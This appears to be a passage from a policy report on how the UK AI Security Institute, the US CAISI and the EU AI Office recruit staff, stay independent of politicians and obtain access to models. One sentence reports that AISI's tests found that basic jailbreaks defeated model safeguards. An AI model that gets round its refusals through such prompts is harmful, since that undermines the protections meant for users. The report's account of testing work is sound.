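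Fixed terms have the most support. They have similar weight in both studies and were among the features that, as a group, were associated with better ratings. But a renewable term still gives politicians leverage over the regulator's head. After Labour won the 1997 election, it declined to reappoint the head of Britain's Office of Fair Trading, and some observers told the *Financial Times* that he had refused politically inspired demands for investigations. A single long term that doesn't end when the government's does would avoid this. In the United States, courts may limit how far Congress can protect such a post from the President.

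**An agency's own budget** remains untested as a protection. In the study of chief executives, funding from industry fees counts as a sign of greater independence, while in the competition study government funding does. The effect of staffing suggests that having enough money to hire matters for reasons other than independence.

Control of hiring has a weight of only 0.13 in the study of chief executives, so the evidence on agency independence has almost no bearing on it. Research on merit systems, especially the study of American post offices, provides better support. Who appoints the agency's head is a separate matter, which Hanretty and Koop dropped from their score because it didn't fit with the other protections. Ennser-Jedenastik's results, however, suggest that politicians make heavy use of their power to appoint heads.

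**A right to publish** is not part of either score. The argument for it is that a testing institute can't build the kind of reputation Carpenter describes if a minister can keep its best work secret. Some results, such as instructions for making a weapon more dangerous, should stay secret, so the right would need exceptions. It would help to let the institute's staff propose those exceptions and to require ministers to give written reasons for blocking anything else, but no study has compared testing bodies with and without such a rule.

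## How did the UK recruit its AI Security Institute?

Britain put AISI inside a ministry, gave it almost none of the legal protections that independent regulators have, and concentrated on hiring good people. AISI is therefore a useful case for judging how much recruitment can achieve without legal independence.

### From one AI researcher to more than 100 technical staff

In June 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology had one AI researcher, Nitarshan Rajkumar, who advised the secretary of state on AI policy. The chair of the AI Security Institute (AISI) recalled this in its *Fourth progress report*, written for the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. By then AISI had more than 30 technical researchers, and it has since grown to more than 100 technical staff.

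AISI made its senior appointments early, which gave it established researchers who could judge later candidates. Geoffrey Irving, Yarin Gal and Chris Summerfield directed research, and Jade Leung, who had joined in October 2023, became chief technology officer.

The team produced work quickly. In April 2024 it tested publicly available models and found that even basic "jailbreaks", prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, defeated their safeguards. It had also tested one frontier model before release, and it published its evaluation software, Inspect, for anyone to use. Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes and independent evaluators now use Inspect. Outsiders have little reason to adopt poor software, so their use of Inspect is better evidence of the staff's competence than AISI's own progress reports.

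### The merit rule and its exceptions

British government departments must appoint civil servants on merit, through fair and open competition. The principle dates from the Northcote–Trevelyan Report of 1854, and Parliament put it into law in the Constitutional Reform and Governance Act 2010. A regulator, the Civil Service Commission, publishes the detailed rules. According to *Exceptions to recruitment on merit* by Kate Owen, the Commission's chief executive, an independent commissioner chairs competitions for the most senior jobs. Departments run the others, and the Commission audits them.

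Section 12 of the Act allows exceptions to open competition when the needs of the civil service justify them, or for schemes such as those that help veterans into work. Departments decide most exceptions themselves. They need the Commission's approval in four situations:

- The salary reaches the minimum for the second senior pay band, which was £97,000 when Owen wrote. This applies at any grade, so it can include a well-paid specialist who manages nobody.
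- The appointment lasts more than two years.
- The department wants to extend or change a fixed-term appointment at that senior level which the Commission had approved.
- The same person had another exception in the previous 12 months.

The Commission can approve the request, reject it, or approve it with conditions such as a shorter term.

AISI approached the Civil Service Commission in 2024 because it was competing for specialists used to much faster hiring. The Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026) explains that they normally expect to start work within a week of applying. The department argued that it needed the team urgently and could not find the skills elsewhere in government.

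The Commission responded by piloting "class approvals". A department that needs approval for an exception normally has to justify each appointment. With a class approval, the Commission agrees in advance to a type of role and a way of filling it, and AISI can then hire within those limits. The conditions included technical and behavioural interviews. AISI also had to report on its use of the approvals, and the Commission monitored its compliance.

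At first the approvals covered only "a small number of individuals". After AISI improved its processes and reporting, the Commission expanded the pilot and raised the department's overall allowance of exceptions. It has since extended the approach to other organisations.

The Commission's account doesn't state how many people AISI hired this way, how long their terms were or how quickly they started. Candidates expected one week, but AISI isn't known to have achieved that speed. Leung said in the same account that the process had allowed AISI "to compete successfully" for sought-after people, but she had helped to design it.

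### Merit hiring by other means?

These appointments are legally exceptions to the usual requirement of merit recruitment, but AISI still tested candidates' skills. The class approvals also keep most of the hiring steps that Nistotskaya and Cingolani credit with making merit-hired officials competent.

| Safeguard | Open competition | AISI's class approvals |
|---|---|---|
| Public notice of the job | Required | Not required |
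| Criteria set in advance | Yes | Yes, for each type of role |
| Several assessments | Usually | Yes, technical and behavioural interviews |
| Check from outside the department | Audit, or a commissioner as chair for senior jobs | Advance approval, reports and monitoring |
| Length of appointment | Can be permanent | Fixed term |

The main drawback of recruiting through personal contacts is that AISI may never hear from good candidates whom none of its staff know. The field is small enough that friendships and shared former employers can influence whom AISI approaches. Interviews reduce the risk of hiring someone incompetent, but they don't reduce the risk of choosing a competent friend over a better candidate whom the staff don't know.

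The arrangement is better at keeping officials independent of individual politicians. The interviews determine who is good enough, and a regulator outside the department limits the number of appointments, so a minister has few jobs to offer supporters. The board that oversaw British colonial appointments after 1930 provided a similar check.

British exceptions could spread as exempt posts did in the American customs houses, especially now that other organisations have class approvals. A department can't raise its own allowance, but it can approve shorter and lower-paid exceptions itself. The Commission publishes only the exceptions it approves at the second senior pay band and above, so outsiders can't use that list to check the junior appointments.

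The class approvals look more like another way of hiring on merit than a retreat from it, but they would become a retreat if departments used them for jobs that an open competition could fill. They also can't explain all of AISI's growth, because AISI had already hired about 30 researchers by May 2024, probably most of them before the pilot began, and it advertises many of its jobs publicly. The Commission does not compare people hired by exception with people hired through competition, so there is no evidence yet on which route finds better evaluators.

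### Selection, nationality and vetting

The AI Security Institute's careers page, *Shape the UK's response to frontier AI*, describes the normal hiring process. Applicants for technical jobs submit a CV and a short statement. They then take one or two skills assessments, such as a technical interview or take-home coding test, and have two to four interviews, including one with the institute's leadership. Hiring a candidate who goes through six of these stages probably takes more than a week.

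Applicants for other jobs have two to four interviews and sometimes give a presentation or complete a task. AISI doesn't require them to answer in the civil service's "STAR" format, in which candidates describe a situation, their task, their action and its result. This probably helps outsiders, since existing officials have had more practice with the format.

AISI can also search widely for technical staff, because it can hire people of almost any nationality for technical jobs and sponsor their visas. Its non-technical staff must meet the ordinary civil service nationality rules, for instance by having Commonwealth citizenship or indefinite leave to remain in Britain.

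Security vetting then restricts what some technical recruits can do. Not every job requires clearance, but the two lower levels usually require at least two years of recent residence in the UK, and the highest usually requires at least ten. AISI could hire an excellent researcher from Toronto this month and be unable to give that person its most secret work until the late 2030s. AISI therefore has the fewest eligible recruits for the work that is hardest to give to outsiders, even though the need for secret knowledge was one of the government's original reasons for testing models itself.

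### Fixed terms, secondments and turnover

People hired by exception have fixed terms, and terms longer than two years need the Commission's approval. To stay, they must usually win an open competition or get another exception. The Commission decides on any second exception that comes within 12 months of the first, so the department can't reward a compliant researcher by promising a quick renewal.

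AISI also hires consultants on contract and takes secondees, who work there temporarily while keeping their jobs elsewhere. In 2024, Britain and Canada planned secondments between their two institutes. Secondments let AISI recruit people who would not resign from another job, but these people leave when the secondment ends. Divided loyalty would be a more obvious problem with a secondee from an AI company.

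The clearest evidence on turnover comes from the leadership. At least three of the four research leaders named in the May 2024 progress report no longer hold those jobs. AISI's careers page lists Irving as its former chief scientist and Gal as its former research director, and Leung stepped down as chief technology officer at the end of September 2026. Four people are too few to show how long AISI's researchers typically stay. However, Lewis found that US federal programmes scored better when their managers had been in the job longer, so these departures may have hurt AISI's work even if it found good replacements.

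### A directorate without a statute

*Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) describes AISI as a directorate of its parent department. No law gives its directors a fixed term, protects its budget or guarantees its right to publish. AISI reports to Parliament through ministers. Peter Kyle, a former secretary of state for the department, for instance, promised in a letter to keep both Houses informed of AISI's work.

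AISI's employees have more protection than the institute does. They are civil servants, and the Civil Service Code requires them to act with impartiality, honesty, objectivity and integrity. Owen confirms that the Code also covers people hired by exception. An official who believes that a colleague has broken the Code can complain to the department and then to the Commission. This could help a tester whose manager ordered a change to a result, but it would help much less if a minister decided not to publish an accurate result.

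AISI's leadership also overlaps with the government it advises. Until the end of September 2026, Leung was both AISI's chief technology officer and the prime minister's adviser on AI. In the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026), the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, credited her with building AISI, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones across Britain.

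A good argument for this kind of dual role is that a technical leader who regularly talks to the prime minister can explain a dangerous result to someone with the power to respond. The drawback is that the same person helps to promote the industry and to test its products. A bad result for a company might embarrass a government that wants it to invest in Britain, and an adviser would know this better than anyone else at AISI. There is no evidence that the dual role influenced any of AISI's findings.

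Some of the overlap remains in Leung's new roles. She is now AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and she planned to join Stanford's Hoover Institution as a part-time fellow. The conflict seems smaller than before, because security advice is closer to AISI's purpose than economic promotion is, and she no longer has a full-time job running its technical work. The government said she changed roles for personal reasons, and nothing in its announcement suggests that politicians forced her out.

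### The letter to the prime minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI's two directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, sent Prime Minister Andy Burnham a letter about the risks of advanced AI. Burnham read parts of it to a parliamentary committee the next day. According to the transcript that the MP Liam Byrne published in *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), the directors wrote that they "remain highly uncertain" but believed AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems.

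In the letter, officials frankly warn the head of their own government and acknowledge their uncertainty, but it is weak evidence of independence. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) states that Burnham asked AISI to publish the letter, so it didn't test whether AISI could publish something against his wishes. The warning also suited Burnham, who had promised in September to put AI at the top of Britain's agenda for its G20 presidency and used the letter to introduce his principles for an international agreement. A letter criticising one of the government's own AI projects would be a much better test of independence.

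Publishing the full text of the letter still let readers separate AISI's conclusion from Burnham's summary of it. Burnham told the committee that the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". *Britain's Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, attributed that phrase to AISI's letter. In the transcript, the phrase is Burnham's own comment on a passage he had just read, in which the directors said it was highly uncertain how far the trend would go.

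Burnham's announcement gave AISI more to do. AISI will publish details of proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, and Burnham offered its expertise to other countries. The Budget had provided another £500 million for purposes including testing frontier AI, cyber defence and protecting schools, hospitals and councils. But Burnham only asked AI companies to be transparent and offered them evaluations by AISI, without announcing a power to make them cooperate.

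### The loss of access in autumn 2026

AISI can test unreleased models only if their developers agree. Dacombe (2026) wrote in *Britain can’t ban its way to AI power* that this access depended on the "good grace" of American companies, and that officials suspected it depended on the US government's too. Events over the following weeks supported that suspicion.

In early September, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 only to selected American organisations. Jones reports that this was the first time Anthropic had bypassed AISI before releasing a model. AISI still tested OpenAI's new Astra model that week. When asked about Mythos 5.1, the Cabinet Office said that AISI "continues to collaborate closely with industry partners, including Anthropic".

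Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September (Kelly, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*). Two days later, Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it. A senior American official said the government wanted to secure US systems first, and that this had been its policy "with every new frontier model". Such a policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's early test of Astra, unless American officials had already finished reviewing that model.

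The White House then changed its mind. On 11 October, the Telegraph reported that American developers could again share models with AISI before release, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which matches the time between the Politico and Telegraph reports. For Anthropic's models the problem had started about three weeks earlier, so 17 days probably understates the interruption.

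AISI presumably had nearly the same researchers, software and budget in late September as in August. Its access changed because of decisions by an American company and the American government. Good staff therefore can't guarantee that a testing body will have new models to test, or that it will see them early enough for its findings to influence their release.

AISI's skill may still have helped it regain access. Companies have more reason to share a model with testers who find real weaknesses, and allies have more reason to want such an institute to continue. Carpenter's theory of reputation would predict some support of this kind. But the news reports don't explain why the White House reversed its decision, and diplomacy between the two governments could have been enough, regardless of AISI's reputation.

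A British law might not have prevented the interruption either. Parliament could require companies to submit a model for testing before they sell it in Britain, which would help if a company didn't want to cooperate. But that requirement would not have applied to Mythos 5.1 while Anthropic offered the model only to American organisations. If the British and US governments gave a company conflicting orders, it could comply with both by keeping its model out of Britain. Legal powers would probably give AISI more leverage over companies than over the US government.

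A longer loss of access would eventually weaken the staff too. AISI pays less than private companies, so it needs other ways to attract researchers, and its careers page lists early access to several frontier models as one benefit of working there. Without early access, its researchers could still test models after release, as they did in April 2024, and develop better evaluation methods. But their warnings would come after the public, including criminals, had begun using the models.

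## How exposed is the US testing centre to political control?

Like AISI, CAISI sits inside a government department and depends on the goodwill of its political superiors. American officials have used their power over CAISI much more openly than British ministers have over AISI. Since 2025 they have changed its name, director and reporting lines, and stopped it from publishing. CAISI's history is therefore a good test of how much a lack of protection from political control matters.

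### A new name and new priorities

The Commerce Department created the institute in November 2023 at President Biden's direction. In June 2025, under President Trump, the department renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping "safety" from the title. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick explained the change by saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*).

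Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reports that CAISI kept evaluating models after significant changes early in Trump's term. It published an evaluation of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, and in May 2026 it expanded its work with American companies. ABC News reports that CAISI has also lost staff but doesn't give a number, so it is hard to judge how much expertise went with them.

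The renaming is weak evidence of improper interference. An elected government is entitled to have its testers study foreign models and national security instead of, say, algorithmic discrimination. The events of 2026 are more troubling because they affected who ran the centre and whether anyone outside government could read its results.

### Burns, Fall and an acting director

In April 2026, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to direct CAISI, but replaced him within days. Accounts differ on whether he had started work. Slashdot's *White House Pushed Out New AI Official After Just Four Days* (2026) quotes a Washington Post report that Burns started on a Monday and the White House pushed him out that Thursday. Mitchell's sources said he was still in the "onboarding process" when the department selected someone else. Both accounts may describe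 the same four days, since new employees often spend their first week onboarding.

The Post's anonymous sources said officials were concerned that Burns had worked at Anthropic, which was in a bitter dispute with the administration. Anthropic had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its technology, and the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, had declared the company a supply-chain risk. According to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*, the Post reported that the White House acted once it realised where Burns had worked. The Commerce Department thanked Burns and gave no reason except that it wanted to go in a different direction.

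If the Post's sources are right, the decision comes close to patronage, though the job didn't go to an unqualified supporter, as it usually would. Burns's replacement, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term. A former employer can also create a real conflict of interest, but a department would normally check for that before choosing a director.

Fall resigned in July after three months. In Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said the appointment was always meant to be temporary. That may be true, but the April statement Mitchell quotes called Fall the "next Director" and mentioned no time limit. Arvind Raman, a former engineering dean who had become director of NIST on 30 June, took over as acting head. The department expected to announce a permanent director within weeks, but in November ABC News reported that Raman was still doing both jobs.

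Straight Arrow's *Third AI leader out in a year* counts Fall as the third testing chief the administration had lost in about a year, a total that includes Burns. Whether or not Burns belongs in that count, nobody has recently led CAISI long enough to learn much about its tests or its dealings with companies. Lewis's findings on managers' time in the job suggest that this turnover hurt CAISI's work, even though Fall and Raman were qualified.

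### The order to stop publishing

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. According to a letter from Senator Budd's office (2026), the order requires the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to run a classified process for measuring the cyber abilities of advanced models. These agencies also decide which models count as "covered frontier models", and the NSA's director decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers. None of the three agencies is part of the Commerce Department.

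A week later, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its reviews. According to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, the Journal described this as a pause while the government carried out the June order. The Standing's *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026) reports that CAISI had done more than 40 evaluations by then. In May, the Commerce Department had also deleted, without explanation, a web page section on CAISI's testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

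There is a reasonable security argument for some secrecy. A report that one model is unusually good at breaking into a certain kind of network would help defenders, but attackers would also learn which model to use. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) lists stronger cyber defences and the protection of American technology from foreign adversaries among the order's aims.

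Ted Budd, a Republican senator, accepted those aims in his letter of 26 June to two White House officials, Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios. He praised the NSA's expertise and wanted it to work with CAISI. But he argued that published findings help researchers outside government, and that CAISI had used its reports on DeepSeek to warn American businesses about security weaknesses in Chinese models. He asked the White House to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible".

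Budd's position is more convincing than the case for a complete halt. CAISI had published its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro on 1 May, and officials could have allowed more such reports while withholding dangerous details about unreleased American models. A short pause to agree rules on classification would be understandable, but Congress was asking about the missing reports in August, and CAISI still wasn't publishing in November.

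There is no evidence that officials changed any of CAISI's results. The government can still benefit from the tests if accurate findings reach decision-makers, but people outside government can no longer check those findings. The halt also keeps CAISI from building the kind of reputation that Carpenter credits with protecting agencies.

### Closer to the White House

In October, the administration planned to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. They would answer to Kratsios, who runs the Office of Science and Technology Policy, and Cairncross, the National Cyber Director. In September, Cairncross's office asked American companies to keep new models from AISI.

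A senior Commerce official told The Information that Lutnick had already invited the two men to help manage CAISI six months earlier. That was in about April, when Burns lost the job, so White House involvement probably began well before the publication halt. In November, ABC News described a looser arrangement of informal reporting to a White House office. Neither report establishes that the three officials have formally moved.

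A White House official gave coordination as the reason for the change, telling The Information that problems working with the Commerce Department showed the need to bring CAISI's leaders closer to decisions on AI. This is plausible. The June order split testing between several agencies, and in October Trump also made Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, his "AI czar". Clayton's task force has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities (DiMolfetta, 2026, *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar*). Warnings from a testing centre several levels down in the Commerce Department could easily go unread. Supporters of the change told ABC News that it might bring CAISI more prominence and money.

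Critics worry that political staff could alter or play down findings to please the technology industry. Reporting to the White House doesn't make that inevitable, but it puts testers closer to people with a political interest in the results. The government could get most of the coordination it wants by sending every finding to the White House and the NIST director at the same time, without putting the White House in charge of the people who write the findings.

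### What a CAISI evaluator signs up to

CAISI's recent job notice uses "direct-hire authority", a fast-track power for occupations with a severe shortage of candidates. It removes the usual preference for military veterans and the rating and ranking of applicants. This saves time, but it also removes a safeguard against favouritism, because a ranking is a record that could reveal it. When an agency has ranked the candidates, an official who picks the ninth-best has to explain why.

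CAISI can extend the appointment up to four years without another competition. That is long enough to learn the work, and someone who joins in late 2026 could stay past the end of the current presidential term in January 2029.

The first year is much less secure. CAISI may require a trial year, after which the job ends unless the employee receives written certification that continued employment "advances the public interest". The agency can consider performance and conduct, but also its own needs and whether keeping the person would advance its goals or the government's. Suppose an evaluator finds in the tenth month that a model from a politically favoured company is dangerous. A superior who dislikes the finding doesn't have to build a case for dismissal, because the job ends if nobody signs the certification.

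The government has used similar language to dismiss many people at once. In February 2025, agencies sent probationary staff a standard letter that gave performance as the reason in every case and said they had not shown that their employment "would be in the public interest". People's World's *Government workers, AFSCME cheer judge's ruling against Trump's firings* reports that Judge Alsup found the directive behind the dismissals unlawful. Under the trial-year terms in CAISI's notice, an agency might also be able to dismiss many people at once by issuing no certificates.

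None of this shows that CAISI has refused to certify anyone for political reasons. A trial year is a sensible precaution when hiring is this quick and the notice describes no technical test. CAISI could keep the trial year but base certification only on performance and conduct, and have a panel decide.

### Could Congress protect the director?

CAISI's director doesn't appear to have a protected term, since the administration replaced Burns so quickly. Congress could try to create one by statute, but it now has less room to do so. In *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), the Supreme Court ruled six to three that Congress could not limit the President's power to dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition and consumer law. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives the executive power to the President alone, so he must be able to remove at will anyone who uses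 it on his behalf. The ruling overturned what remained of *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 precedent that had supported independent commissions. On the same day, the Court upheld the Federal Reserve governors' protection from dismissal at will because of the Federal Reserve's distinct history.

A protected term for CAISI's director might still survive in two ways. First, CAISI may not exercise executive power in the Court's sense. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) explains that the Court meant carrying out a law against private parties, for instance by issuing binding rules, judging cases or suing. CAISI makes voluntary agreements and measures models. However, the Court declined to define the limits of executive power, and nobody has tested this argument for a body like CAISI.

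Second, the director may be an "inferior officer", someone with significant legal authority who works under a more senior official. Under *United States v. Perkins* (1886), Congress can restrict the removal of such officers when a department head appoints them. *Inferior Officers Protections Post-Slaughter* (Baker, Bednar and Wildermuth, 2026) discusses the first ruling on this question since *Slaughter*. The judge held that *Perkins* still applied in the case of Mary Comans, the former chief financial officer of the federal disaster agency, who had managed about 450 people. The administration disagrees, and Baker and colleagues expect the question to reach the Supreme Court soon.

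The law therefore makes it hard for CAISI to be both powerful and independent. If Congress lets CAISI fine companies or demand access to their models, the centre will be using executive power, and protecting its director from removal will be harder to defend in court. A testing institute without those powers might be easier to insulate from political control.

Congress could also regulate what CAISI does instead of who can dismiss its head. The Congressional Research Service observes that the Supreme Court has never questioned general procedural rules for how agencies work. A law requiring CAISI to publish its unclassified results within a set period, such as 60 days, would be narrower than those rules, but it looks safer than a fixed term. It would also deal directly with the June halt, since a director with a fixed term could still have been ordered not to publish.

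### Career posts without appeal rights

A separate change weakens tenure protection for career staff in Schedule Policy/Career, a category for posts that influence policy. Agencies must still fill these posts on merit, but the people in them lose the standard procedures and appeals against dismissal. The Office of Personnel Management, or OPM (2026), has also moved enforcement of the bans on political discrimination and whistleblower retaliation for these posts from the Office of Special Counsel to the employing agency. Staff may therefore have to complain to the organisation that mistreated them.

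Trump moved the first posts into Schedule Policy/Career on 3 June 2026. The White House order, *Implementing Schedule Policy/Career in the Excepted Service* (2026), argues that existing rules make dismissal too hard. It cites a survey in which barely two-fifths of federal supervisors thought they could remove someone for serious misconduct, and only a quarter thought they could remove a serious underperformer. Those are real problems if the survey is accurate, but managers could deal with poor performance through faster procedures that still allow an appeal.

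FEDagent's *Federal Workforce Shift Begins as 8,000 Positions Move into Schedule Policy/Career* reports that the order affects 8,000 employees, about 97% of them in senior grades. These figures are hard to verify because the order's 200-page appendix identifies posts by internal codes (Defense One, 2026). The NIST entry has only four codes, all for policy advisers or their supervisors and none for evaluators or engineers. It doesn't show whether any of the advisers work at CAISI.

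Most of CAISI's technical staff therefore seem to be outside the new category for now. Agency heads can ask to add posts if they judge that the work involves making or advocating policy. Running a cyber test doesn't fit that description well, though an evaluator who regularly briefs senior officials would come closer. Protect Democracy's *Amended Complaint* (2026) asks a federal court to reject the whole scheme as a breach of protections Congress enacted. The Congressional Research Service's *Schedule Policy/Career* notes that Congress has also given the President substantial authority in this area, so the outcome is uncertain.

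The administration has dismissed other career staff by relying directly on the President's constitutional powers, regardless of what civil service law requires, but courts have begun to resist. In October, a judge ruled that the Justice Department had illegally fired Maurene Comey, a federal prosecutor, and ordered it to reinstate her with back pay. The department has appealed (Lorrain, 2026, *Judge Rules Against Politicalization of DOJ's Workforce*). In December, another judge let a dismissed immigration judge's case go ahead (Wagner, 2026, *Judge allows challenge to Trump administration's Article II firing of immigration judge*).

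CAISI's evaluators should have a stronger legal position than a prosecutor, because they have no authority over anyone outside government and so are probably ordinary employees, not officers. But their rights may be hard to enforce. Baker and colleagues argue that the board that hears federal employees' appeals is no longer impartial, since the President can now dismiss its members at will. Going to court is slow. Comans lost her job in February 2025 and waited more than 16 months for a ruling on her protection. An evaluator with at most a four-year appointment and offers from AI companies would probably leave rather than wait that long.

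### How many testers can CAISI afford?

ABC News puts CAISI's annual budget at $10 million, while IFP puts it at $15 million. Both can be right, because ABC News counts only the regular funding. Congress appropriated up to $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year. CAISI also had a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over 2025 and 2026, which added about $5 million a year. The loan period ended in September 2026, so the lower figure is now the safer guide to the funding CAISI can rely on.

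IFP estimates that each technical employee costs about $350,000 a year, including salary and the overheads of employing someone at NIST. Dividing a budget by that figure gives the largest technical staff it could support if CAISI spent money on nothing else:

$10,000,000 / $350,000 ≈ 28 people

CAISI also needs support staff, contractors and computing power. IFP adds 10% to staff costs for other overheads, then 10% of that total for contracts and grants and 8% for computing. This raises the cost per person to $350,000 × 1.10 × 1.18, or about $454,000. IFP also assumes one support employee, at the same cost, for every six to ten technical ones. Including support staff brings the total to roughly $500,000–530,000 per technical employee.

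| Annual budget | Technical staff if nothing else is funded | Technical staff after IFP's other costs |
|---|---|---|
| $10 million (regular funding) | 28 | 19–20 |
| $15 million (with the loan) | 42 | 28–30 |
| $27 million (White House request for 2027) | 77 | 51–54 |
| $84 million (IFP's proposal) | 240 | 158–168 |

These are estimates of how many staff each budget could pay for, not counts of CAISI's staff. IFP acknowledges that its flat rate is too high for administrators and too low for senior researchers, but the table still gives a fair idea of scale. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, and CAISI's regular funding would pay for about a fifth as many. IFP's proposal would give CAISI a larger technical team than AISI's.

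IFP wants CAISI to grow. It calculates that the United States would spend $850 million a year if it devoted the same share of government spending to testing as Britain does. That figure is a poor guide to need, because testing a model costs about the same whichever government does it. IFP's $84 million estimate is better founded, since IFP built it up from CAISI's assigned tasks and compared the staffing with similar organisations. IFP also describes a $26 million version, almost exactly the size of the White House request for 2027, that would run basic evaluations but have little capacity for work with industry and other countries.

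### Money or insulation?

CAISI's small budget and its political troubles have caused different kinds of harm, though critics often mention them together. With about 20 or 30 technical staff, CAISI has to choose between testing more models, testing each one thoroughly and building new tasks for the next generation of models. IFP blames policymakers' infrequent briefings on a lack of expert capacity. Legal protection from political control would not give the centre more people to do this work.

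A larger budget would not have kept Burns in the job or let CAISI publish after June. If Congress had granted the full $84 million a year earlier, the same officials could have given the same orders, and some 160 testers would have been writing reports that the public couldn't read. The government would still have gained from better findings, even classified ones, but researchers, businesses and allied governments would have gained much less.

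Before the June publication halt, the White House's budget request had asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI, nearly three times its regular funding, partly to test frontier models more quickly. The White House apparently wanted both more testing and control over the results, so a plan to defund the centre can't explain the halt.

CAISI's funding source also affects its independence. IFP suggests the executive could expand CAISI without waiting for Congress by moving money from NIST's research account of about $1.1 billion, roughly 70% of which is flexible. This would be quick, but officials who can add $20 million at their discretion can also take it away after an unwelcome report. Money that Congress appropriates specifically for CAISI would be harder to use as a threat.

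The staff departures are the hardest harm to explain. Researchers may have left because companies pay more, because they expected political interference or because CAISI could no longer publish their work. Without exit interviews or even a public count of departures, it isn't possible to tell how many would have stayed for a larger salary and how many for a more independent centre.

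## What staffing does EU law require, and has it been met?

No law guarantees AISI or CAISI enough qualified staff, but the EU has tried to guarantee this for its own regulators. The AI Act lists the expertise that national authorities must have, and in a 2026 amendment the EU promised the AI Office "adequate resources". The EU is therefore the best test so far of whether governments hire staff when the law requires them to.

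### The duties in the current law

The most detailed staffing duty applies to member states, which supervise most AI systems other than the general-purpose models themselves. Each state had until 2 August 2025 to designate at least one market surveillance authority, which polices AI systems on sale, and one notifying authority, which approves the bodies that check high-risk systems.

The current text of the European Commission's *Article 70* requires these authorities to have "a sufficient number of personnel permanently available". Between them, the staff must understand AI, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety risks, and the relevant standards and laws. States must review these needs every year and report to the Commission on money and staff every two years.

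Staff can probably be "permanently available" without being permanently employed. A full-time worker on a three-year contract would seem to qualify, while a university laboratory that helps when asked probably would not. The article doesn't define a "sufficient" number of staff.

The amending law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the CADE Project's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force*. It left the staffing duty in Article 70 unchanged and added to Article 64 a promise of adequate resources for the AI Office. That promise applies "without prejudice to the budgetary procedure", so the number of people the Office can hire still depends on the EU's annual budget. A request for enough "permanent personnel" with deep technical expertise appears only in the Omnibus's preamble, which helps courts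 interpret the law but doesn't create a duty.

| Article | Who it covers | Staffing requirement | Independence requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70 | National authorities | Enough permanently available staff with the listed expertise | Must act independently, impartially and without bias |
| 64 | AI Office | Adequate resources, subject to the budget | None |
| 68 | Scientific panel | Up-to-date scientific or technical expertise | Independent of AI providers, and no instructions from anyone |
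| 92 | Outside experts who evaluate models for the Commission | Same criteria as the panel | Same criteria as the panel |

The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the AI Office evaluate a general-purpose model, either to check compliance when the company's documents don't settle it or to investigate systemic risks. This is the power that depends most on skilled staff. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Office demand the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the company's employees have. The Office can also make the company switch off logging that would reveal what the testers are doing. AISI has to negotiate for anything similar.

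Each decision ordering access must specify the technical means, tools and components the company has to provide. An official who doesn't know what a good evaluation needs could easily order the wrong ones, so in this case stronger legal powers make technical staff more necessary.

### How many people does the AI Office have?

In July 2026, a Commission official told Tech Policy Press that the AI Office had 145 staff in six teams, with 34 working on regulation and compliance and 38 on AI safety. Other counts of the safety team are similar. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) gives 36, while the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, told a member of the European Parliament that the team had over 40 people.

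Virkkunen said that most of the safety team had technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. The team therefore has between about 20 and 40 technical people, and other teams may have a few more. AISI has more than 100 technical staff, so the EU's regulator is closer in size to CAISI, whose regular budget would pay for about 20.

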